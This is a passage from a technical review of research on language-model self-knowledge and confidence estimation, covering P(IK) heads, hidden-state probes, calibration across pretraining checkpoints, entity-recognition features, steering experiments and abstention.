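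The evidence for that is weak. Page views measure how famous a subject is, but a question about an obscure person's occupation may be easier than one about an obscure film's director, and such differences could account for a correlation of this size. The figure also combines several models, so a model that knew more and stated higher confidence would raise it even if it couldn't tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. The models wrote out their reasoning before giving a confidence, so they could have judged the facts they had just recalled.

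A stricter method is to compare two answers that a model gives to the same question, one right and one wrong. A predictor that uses only the question can do no better than chance (50%) on such pairs. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports this test on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion weights that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A probe read the hidden states for the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in responses that had not stated an answer by then.

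On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the model's output tokens. On a further 1,164 questions, those token probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.05, which was not statistically significant. So question difficulty could explain most of the probe's success across questions.

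The probe scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 54 of 73 pairs (74%), which question difficulty could not explain. If the pairs were independent, the true rate would probably lie between about 64% and 84%, so the result is unlikely to be luck. However, it comes from one small model and one kind of logic problem, and the same test was inconclusive on GSM8K and on another version of the model.

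A separate language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of the signal was also visible in the text. A P(IK) head could not use this signal, because the head gives its estimate before the model has written any reasoning.

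## Does the estimate follow the model's knowledge when that changes?

Changing what a model knows is a sharper test of an estimator than prediction on similar questions. On similar questions, the model's success varies with the questions' difficulty, so an estimator can do well by judging difficulty alone. When one model learns an answer, the question doesn't become easier for other models. Suppose a model gets a question right 20% of the time and a P(IK) head correctly gives it 0.2. After more training on new text, the model gets it right 95% of the time. A head that responds to the model's state should now give about 0.95 without being retrained, while one that responds only to the wording will still give 0.2.

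Few experiments change what the model can answer without changing the text, which requires changing the model's weights. Some of the rest give the estimator a new kind of question, which changes the text but not the model. Others add an article or a hint to the prompt, which changes both what the model can answer and the text.

### New tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained a P(IK) head only on trivia and tested it on four other tasks. The table compares this head with one trained on every task listed except GSM8K.

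| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Short Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

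The trivia head was better at ranking arithmetic problems than trivia questions, but its probabilities were poor on most new tasks and usually too low. On LAMBADA it gave nearly every question a low score, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always guessing 0.5. Training on more tasks also helped on GSM8K, which neither head had seen, although it made the head overconfident instead of underconfident. The GSM8K Brier scores make the heads look better than they are because the model gets most of those problems wrong.

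Transfer also improved with model size. This fits the self-knowledge view, but larger models may just be better at estimating how hard an unfamiliar task is.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used a probe's scores to train models to state their confidence on factual questions. Similarly, the probe's ranking carried over to competition maths, but its calibration did not.

Two datasets can differ in writing style, in subject and in how the examiners chose the wrong answers, so if a probe does worse on one than the other, the reason is hard to identify. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, varied these separately. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write them in four styles, from textbook prose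 to internet slang. They trained probes on the textbook versions, using the hidden states of four open models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

| What changed | Average fall in the probe's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Different exam: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Different exam: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues rewrote MedMCQA questions in the format of the training exam and found that the difference in format did not explain the largest fall. They concluded that the probe's signal depends partly on the structure of the dataset. Their comparison probably overstates how well the probe handled changes in style, because they used the test data to choose the best layer for each style but kept one fixed layer for the other exams. They also supplied the answers that the probes classified, so the probes measured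 whether a model can recognise a true medical claim, not whether it would have answered correctly itself.

Yax and colleagues found that a model's trained confidence follows its accuracy on questions similar to the training questions, and its output consistency (how strongly it favours one option) on less similar ones. The shift was clear in the models they trained on arithmetic. When these models predicted their accuracy on other arithmetic questions, their confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency, by 0.23 on average. On science and medical questions, it correlated more strongly with consistency, by 0.14.

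A head that measures consistency should respond when the model changes, but its response should be the same whether the model has become sure of a right answer or a wrong one.

### New context

The P(IK) head from 2022 was trained on questions alone, but its estimates also changed when the prompt included reference material. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the 52-billion-weight model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, which gives the founding date in its first sentence, before the question.

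They repeated this with the Wikipedia articles that accompany the TriviaQA questions. The articles raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

They also added hints to GSM8K problems, which the head had not been trained on. The hints were worked solutions cut off at different points. P(IK) generally rose as the prompt included more of the solution, and this pattern was more consistent for the head trained on four tasks. They then tested that head with two kinds of unhelpful hint. Solutions in which the model had reached a wrong answer still raised P(IK), though less than good hints did. Hints written for a different problem lowered it.

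An estimator that had learned only the model's weak subjects could not do this, because the subject of the rodeo question is the same with or without the article. But another language model could also connect the article to the question, or see that a hint concerns the wrong problem. Kadavath and colleagues did not run these tests with a head built on a different network, so their results are evidence against a simple lookup of topics but not against a general skill of judging questions.

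The experiment compared P(IK) with and without the article, so it also doesn't show whether P(IK) rose by as much as the model's success rate. Comparing the two matters most for the irrelevant hints. P(IK) should fall if such hints distract the model and make it answer correctly less often. If the model succeeds just as often with them, a drop in P(IK) means the head is responding to the text of the prompt rather than to the model's chance of success.

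*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) describes a failure of this second kind in models that had no confidence training. The researchers asked small models whether they were confident they could answer a question, with passages from a search system added to the prompt. Weakly related passages made the models more likely to say "no" even when they could have answered from memory, while closely related passages helped. The researchers observed this during development rather than in a controlled experiment.

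A better test would give the same article to two models, only one of which can extract the answer from it. Only that model's estimate should then rise, whereas both would rise if the heads were responding to the prompt alone.

### Changing the weights

Some estimators don't update when the model's weights change. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the whole model along with the head, so if the original model later learned a new fact, the copy's estimates would not reflect it. A probe avoids this problem because it reads the changed model's hidden states. A LoRA correction can also work because it can be added to the changed weights.

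Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, used LoRA to test whether confidence training still works after a model's knowledge changes. They studied Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B, three open models with published checkpoints, which are copies saved during pretraining. For each Olmo model, they trained one LoRA correction on checkpoints from 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through, then added it, unchanged, to the checkpoints at 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. For Marin, they trained on the first three of six checkpoints and tested on the last three.

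The correction teaches the model to rate a proposed answer from 0 to 9, so the target is P(True), not P(IK). Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 51.9% at the first Olmo 3 7B checkpoint to 65.6% at the last.

On the full test set, the old correction seemed to work well on the later checkpoints, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88 on TriviaQA. But Wang and colleagues also tried a control that ignored the change, reusing an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers for the later checkpoints' answers to the same questions. This control had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84. The model could still answer most of the questions it could answer early in pretraining, so even an outdated estimate looked good.

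They therefore looked at questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another did not, which they call a knowledge contrast set. Between the 40% and 100% checkpoints, Olmo 3 7B's correctness changed on 753 of 4,960 TriviaQA questions. It began answering 527 correctly and stopped answering 226 correctly, so the test covers forgetting as well as learning. On each question, a good estimator should assign higher confidence to the right answer than to the wrong one.

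Their score for this is the share of pairs the estimator orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect estimator scores 1, while a score of 0.33 means the estimator orders about two pairs in three correctly. Gained and lost answers count equally, because otherwise an estimator could do well just by giving the later checkpoint higher estimates. The table gives the results on TriviaQA.

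| Source of the confidence | Olmo 3 7B | Marin 8B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint's confidence, reused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old correction added to the later checkpoints | 0.333 | 0.227 | 0.285 |
| Early checkpoint with the old correction, judging the later checkpoints' answers | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.290 |
| Later checkpoints' own probability for their answers, no training | 0.297 | 0.263 | 0.362 |
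| Early checkpoint's probability for the same answers, no training | 0.211 | 0.277 | 0.288 |
| Correction trained on the later checkpoints | 0.379 | 0.349 | 0.384 |

The second row shows that the old correction responds when the model's knowledge changes. It orders 61% to 67% of the pairs correctly and does better on questions from the quiz show Jeopardy, scoring 0.397 to 0.476.

The third row makes this much weaker evidence of self-knowledge. An early checkpoint, with no access to the later weights, judged the later checkpoints' answers. It did about as well on the two Olmo models and better on Marin. An early checkpoint can do this even when it would have answered wrongly itself, because it may still rate the right answer as more plausible than a later checkpoint's mistake. The old correction may therefore work on later checkpoints mainly by judging the answers, as the general-skill view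 predicts. The old correction beat both controls in only three of six cases across both datasets, measured by AUROC on the contrast sets.

For both Olmo models, the later checkpoints' untrained probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the early checkpoint's did. The changed model therefore had some information about its new answers that the earlier version lacked, but the trained correction did not reliably use it.

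Even a correction trained directly on the later checkpoints ordered fewer than 70% of the TriviaQA pairs correctly. Its advantage over the old correction largely disappeared on biomedical questions, where both did poorly.

Wang and colleagues also tested Xiao and colleagues' shared estimator, which is built on Qwen3-8B and reads only the question and the answer. For Olmo 3 7B, it matched the correction trained on the later checkpoints on the contrast sets, but it did worse for Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B. Qwen3-8B itself could answer fewer of the questions in those two models' contrast sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fixed outside judge can't keep up with a model that continues to improve. This is an important practical limit, but the general-skill view also predicts it, since a judge with less knowledge of the subject should do worse.

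### Why the old estimator sometimes fails

Different estimators can fit the same model equally well but may perform differently when the model changes. Wang and colleagues trained one correction on Olmo 3 7B's 10% checkpoint and another on its 100% checkpoint. On the final model, the two had similar AUROCs on TriviaQA, 0.870 and 0.885. On the 10% checkpoint, the early correction had an AUROC of 0.860 and the late one only 0.671.

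They suggest that features a network develops early tend to persist, while an estimator trained late can rely on features that did not exist earlier. This favours transfer from earlier to later versions of a model, which is what developers need when they train an estimator on the current version and keep using it after the model is updated.

In another experiment, they trained one correction on two checkpoints at once, with true grades for the earlier checkpoint and random grades for the later one. Its performance generally collapsed on the later checkpoint but did not suffer on the earlier one. A good score on one version of a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the estimator will work on the next.

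Training on several checkpoints should favour features that last across checkpoints. Compared with training on a single early checkpoint, it raised Marin's AUROC on the TriviaQA contrast sets from 0.642 to 0.806. Most of this improvement may have come from learning that later checkpoints are more accurate, because a rule that always trusted the later checkpoint had an AUROC of 0.783. The score for ordering pairs, which trusting later checkpoints cannot raise, rose only from 0.221 to 0.227.

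### Edited facts and changed behaviour

Knowledge editing alters a model's weights to replace particular facts, so it allows a more controlled test than continued pretraining, which changes thousands of facts at once. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Hasegawa and colleagues, which found that editing made models underconfident, as measured by their token probabilities. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that a series of edits worsened a confidence-based error measure by 0.107, compared with 0.005 for a control. Neither result shows confidence rising to match the new facts.

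Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) give better evidence, in *Introspective Coupling*, that a trained self-report can follow a change in behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how removing part of the prompt, such as a hint suggesting option A, would change its answer. They took the training labels from the original model and never updated them. Training changed some of the model's behaviour, so on some test questions the original and trained models reacted differently to the same hint.

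On these questions, the trained model's predictions matched its own new behaviour more often than the old behaviour it had learned to describe. They matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints on exam questions, 82% for moral judgements of stories and 63% for refusals of requests. Both models received the same prompts, so the text alone could not have shown how the trained model would react.

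The effect depended on a penalty that Guo and colleagues added during training for drifting away from the original behaviour. Without it, the predictions matched the original model's behaviour better than the trained model's own. The predictions were also about behaviour, not correctness, so the result doesn't show that a confidence estimate would follow a gain in knowledge.

### A test without the answer

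Wang and colleagues' estimator takes the answer as input, and the answer usually changes when the model's knowledge does. Testing P(IK) instead would keep the input text the same, because it is estimated from the question alone. One could train a probe on a model's hidden states for bare questions, then choose a thousand obscure questions the model gets wrong and divide them into four groups. The model would learn the right answers to the first group and false answers to the second. For the third it would read other facts about the same people and places, and for the fourth only unrelated text. The same probe would then score all the questions again, without retraining.

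| What the model learns | Its success rate | An estimate of difficulty | A signal of recall or consistency | A true estimate of its own success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Rises | Stays low | Rises | Rises |
| A false answer | Stays low | Stays low | Rises | Stays low |
| Other facts about the subject | Stays low | May rise | Stays low | Stays low |
| Nothing relevant | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |

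The third group is necessary because a model that has read a lot about an obscure person may start to represent that person as famous. The output of a probe that measures fame would then rise even though the model still can't answer the question. The fourth group shows how much the extra training disturbs the probe's output, since any change to the weights can shift the hidden states the probe uses.

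The second group is the hardest case for the self-knowledge view, because a model that has firmly learned a false answer would probably become more confident, like the one that nearly always answers "Sydney". If P(IK) rose equally in the first two groups and stayed low in the others, the probe would be tracking what the model has stored, whether or not it is true.

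## Which internal state is read, and does the model use it?

Besides testing an estimator by retraining the model on new facts, researchers can find the hidden states that carry information about correctness and alter them to see whether the model's behavior changes.

### Finding a signal or building one

A probe can only find information that was already in the hidden states, while fine-tuning can add some, so a fine-tuned head's success is weaker evidence about the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may strengthen a faint signal that the model already had or teach it a new skill, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. The head need not even read the state of the model it predicts. For example, Kapoor and colleagues' Mistral estimator predicted whether LLaMA's answers were correct.

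A probe can succeed by reading information that the network never uses. For example, a probe could probably recover the length of a question from the hidden states, but that wouldn't show that the model uses the length to set its confidence.

To find out whether a model uses a state, researchers change it. In steering, they add a vector $v$, which represents some property, to the hidden state $h$ while the model runs:

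$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the push. In patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another. In ablation, they replace the hidden state with an average over many questions, which removes whatever was specific to the current question.

### Known and unknown names

In an early study of this kind, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal state that shows whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

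The researchers searched the hidden states with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

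Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the smaller, 2-billion-weight model. When they added the unknown-name feature, it refused almost every question about unknown names and also a question about a famous basketball player. When they added the known-name feature, it invented facts about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. Altering the weights so that the model could no longer write to the unknown-name direction greatly reduced refusals. They had found these features in the base model, before any training to refuse, so chat training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

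This is good evidence that the model uses the state, although the added vector was large, about twice as long as the hidden state. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The state concerns a name rather than an answer, and a model may know a singer well enough to recall several facts about her and still give the wrong birthplace.

### Recall and correctness

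A model can make mistakes about familiar names by relying on associations from its training text. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago", in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* This association leads the model to the right answer when it completes a sentence about where he studied, but to the wrong one when the sentence is about where he was born. They argue that the same internal process produces both answers, so the two are hard to distinguish using hidden states.

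To test this, they gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual sentences to complete. For each wrong answer, they blocked the attention that carries information from the name in the sentence to the position where the model answers, and measured how far its output probabilities shifted. A large shift meant the answer depended on the name. They called a mistake "associated" if its shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated mistakes and 7,381 unassociated ones.

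The table shows how well several signals separated LLaMA's correct answers from each kind of mistake, as AUROCs.

| Signal | Associated mistakes | Unassociated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

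All five signals detected unassociated mistakes well. On associated mistakes, the best probe reached an AUROC of only 0.69, and the answer's probability did no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored information, not whether that information is true. The AUROC of 0.69 suggests that the states also contain a little information about truth.

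This contrast comes partly from how they sorted the mistakes. They chose the associated mistakes because these depended on the name about as much as correct answers did, and this alone would make them harder to separate from correct answers. But the two groups were also alike in ways that the sorting didn't use. For example, corrupting the hidden states for the name itself had a similar effect on both.

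A head that detects only recall can still score very well. Suppose a head recognised perfectly which of LLaMA's answers were correct or associated, but couldn't tell these two groups apart. It would give each of them a confidence of 3,506/4,912, or 0.71, so an associated mistake such as "Obama was born in Chicago" would get the same confidence as a correct answer. It would give every unassociated mistake 0. Its ECE would be 0, and its Brier score would be 0.08, against 0.20 for a constant guess. Its AUROC would be 0.84 + 0.16/2 = 0.92, because it would rank every correct answer above the unassociated mistakes, which make up 84% of all mistakes, and tie correct answers with the other 16%.

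This matters most for famous subjects, which people ask about most. Among the least famous third of subjects, only 1% of LLaMA's answers were associated mistakes. Among the most famous third, 52% were correct, 14% were associated mistakes and 34% were unassociated mistakes. In that group, about one in five of the answers that looked recalled was wrong.

Training the model to say that it doesn't know had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions on which it would make unassociated mistakes and to keep its correct answers. Afterwards it refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated mistakes, but only 28% of those that led to associated mistakes, which was no higher than the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. When they instead trained it to refuse questions that led to associated mistakes, it refused only 33% of new ones.

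An earlier paper, *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024), was more optimistic. It found that a model's hidden states responded differently to a question paired with a correct answer than to the same question paired with a hallucinated one. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because recognising a wrong answer in the prompt is a different task from noticing that a recalled fact is false while completing a sentence. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar gap in the Volvo example, where a probe ranked the right answer first although the model almost never produced it.

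### When the model forms the confidence it states

A model that writes "Confidence: 80%" could work out the number when asked, or it could report an assessment it made earlier. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly using Google's Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. Their prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request to rate the answer, ending in a colon. The hidden state at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the state at the line break can't reflect the request.

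They found that the model had largely formed its confidence by the line break. Steering there raised or lowered the model's stated confidence, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, which is consistent with the information moving from the line break to the colon. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

Another experiment copied the hidden state at the line break from a question the model was unsure about into a run where the model was confident. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had a smaller effect, so the state seems to contain a confidence level and not just the content of the answer.

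They also blocked attention between particular tokens. When the final colon could not attend to the question or the answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. When it could not attend to the line break, about 21% changed with a short prompt. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could also travel through the many tokens in between.

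Kumaran and colleagues interpret the stored state as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Even so, stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the answer's average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Probes could also predict correctness and confidence at positions where steering had no effect, so a successful probe doesn't show what the model uses.

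*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) argues that models have a good estimate of their accuracy but don't draw on it when they state their confidence. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked, but their weight vectors were nearly at right angles (cosine similarity below 0.04).

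Right angles between the weights don't show that the two signals are unrelated. If the probes have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the covariance of their scores is

$$\text{Cov}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h) = w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2$$

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, which correlate at 0.9 across questions. A probe that uses only the first entry and a probe that uses only the second have weights at right angles, but their scores correlate at 0.9. The two actual probes also trained on hidden states from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence.

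Miao and Ungar's practical result is more convincing. They found a direction that controls stated confidence, and steering along it moved Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on maths problems from 18% to 86%. They then used the first probe to estimate the model's accuracy and steered its stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This suggests that confidence training partly teaches the model to connect an existing signal to the confidence it states. That would help explain how ConfTuner improved stated confidence so much with only 2,000 graded answers.

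### Abstaining and changing answers

If a model uses its confidence, it should decline to answer when its confidence is low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a second study from the same group, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 obscure factual questions with four options each. They measured each model's confidence from the probability it assigned to its chosen option, then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

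GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. An increase of 0.1 in its earlier confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's wording or difficulty did. The measure of difficulty was GPT-4o's success rate over 20 attempts with the options in different orders, which is close to what P(IK) is supposed to estimate. GPT-4o's decision to abstain therefore followed its confidence on one attempt much more closely than its actual chance of success.

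Abstaining also raised accuracy only slightly. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them, and 69.1% of those it chose to answer when it could abstain. With perfect judgement about which questions to skip, it could have answered as many questions as it chose to and got all of them right.

To test for a causal link, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B toward lower or higher confidence. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. The steering vectors were a few per cent as long as the hidden state, so this intervention was much gentler than the one on entity features.

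The way Kumaran and colleagues built the vector weakens their conclusion. They compared questions on which the model gave its best option a much higher probability than "abstain" with questions on which the two probabilities were closer. The vector therefore probably includes the tendency to abstain, and pushing against that tendency would reduce abstention whether or not the model has a separate sense of confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from "abstain" to the real options, but the model always chose its most probable option, so that shift is nearly the same thing as abstaining less.

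Their evidence from stated confidence avoids this problem, because the model rated its answers in a separate run with no option to abstain. In all four models, these ratings helped predict abstention even after controlling for the option probabilities, although they were worse at predicting correctness. The hidden states at the point of answering predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and any information they contained about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention. The models seem to act on a confidence signal that isn't a very good guide to whether they are right.

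A third study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), examined whether the state at the line break also affects how a model checks its work. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again. It approved 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had judged wrong, compared with 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

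The researchers measured the model's ability to detect its errors with $d'$, a score from the psychology of perception:

$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers approved}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers approved})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, and a $d'$ of 0 means that the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones. On 1,000 questions, replacing the answer's tokens with averages lowered $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break alone, in one layer, raised $d'$ to 0.89, so that state is enough to bring back most of the ability. But the model doesn't depend on it, because ablating it had no effect without also ablating the last token of the answer, which seems to contain the same information.

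Token probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which wrong answers the model would catch (AUROC 0.48). The model's stated confidence did better (0.74), and a probe at the line break did best (0.96). The 0.96 measures how well the probe predicted the model's verdict, and the model missed two thirds of the mistakes.

### What a numerical rating measures

Asking a model for a rating can change the state the rating is supposed to describe. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied this in *Don't Ask*, using eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights. During conversations, they asked the models to rate four affective states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with the outputs of probes trained to detect the same states. They didn't ask about confidence in answers.

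The ratings followed probe readings taken after the question more closely than those taken before it. Where a rating and its probe were positively and significantly related, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings before the question and 13.6% after it. The question moved the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, but a neutral question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far.

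The ratings were also not specific. A rating related more strongly to its own probe than to the probes for the other three states in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Steering along a probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the models used these directions, but a rating can depend on an internal state and still be a poor measure of it.

Stated confidence does better on the first test, since Kumaran and colleagues traced it to a state that exists before the request. No comparable test shows whether it is specific. The rating might also respond to how fluent the answer is or how familiar the topic seems. Ghosh and colleagues found a low correlation between numerical and verbal ratings, which gives some reason to suspect that the format of the question matters too.

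### Second-order networks and representing one's own state

An internal state can help predict whether a model will be right without being about the model. Some theories of consciousness give a central role to higher-order representations, which are mental states about one's other mental states. In papers from 2007 and 2010, the psychologists Axel Cleeremans, Bert Timmermans and Antoine Pasquali studied this idea with simple networks. A first network learned a task, such as sorting patterns into categories. A second network took the first one's internal states as input and learned to bet high or low on whether the first network's answer was right. The researchers wanted to turn knowledge *in* a network, which shows only in how well it does its task, into knowledge *for* the network, which it can use as information. They regarded the second network as a limited form of this.

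A probe trained on correctness labels has the same design, with the language model as the first network and the probe as the second. One requirement for a trained head to represent the model's own state is that its function is to indicate that state, so that it is mistaken when its output doesn't match the state. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" is wrong about the tank because its function is to indicate the fuel level. Engine heat after a long drive is also related to how much fuel is left, but it can't be wrong about the fuel because it doesn't have that function. Trained heads meet this requirement better than untrained signals do. Training on grades gives a head the function of indicating the model's success, so a high score for "Obama was born in Chicago" is an error.

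The signal should also follow the model's own state when the text stays the same. The evidence for this is weaker, because a head can predict correctness fairly well by judging the question alone. The small self-prediction advantage on factual questions, which appears only in the later layers, suggests that probes detect something about the particular model. Recall is the best candidate, but a head that reads recall is better described as detecting that the model has something stored about the question than as predicting that it will be right.

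Finally, the model has to be able to use the signal. A probe's output goes to the researcher and is not fed back to the model. The same is true of a separate head's score, unless someone adds it to the prompt. But when the model states its confidence, the number becomes part of the text and can influence what the model writes next.

The state at the line break comes closest to meeting this last requirement without any confidence training, since it influences both the model's stated confidence and its checks. Kumaran and colleagues describe this as a second-order system, following Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw's theory of human confidence. In a first-order system, confidence comes from the same signal that chose the answer, so the system can't conclude that its answer is wrong. A second-order system evaluates the answer with a partly separate signal. But a separate evaluation need not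 be about the system making it, since a teacher who marks a pupil's work is evaluating only the work.

One of their experiments suggests that the model's checks are of this kind. They gave Gemma plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, labelled as another candidate's. Gemma's $d'$ was 2.57 on these and 1.67 on its own answers, so it was better at catching mistakes it had not made. An ability that works at least as well on another model's answers doesn't require the model to represent its own state.

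A stronger candidate is a signal for whether the model can correct a mistake, since that depends on what else it knows. In 856 cases where Gemma changed a wrong answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that a probe at the line break weakly predicted which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.61), while Gemma's stated confidence and the strength of its verdict did not. The probe still helped after they controlled for how often Gemma answered the question correctly over 20 attempts. Only about a third of the changes succeeded, whether or not Gemma had judged the original answer wrong, so it doesn't seem to use this information when it decides what to revise.
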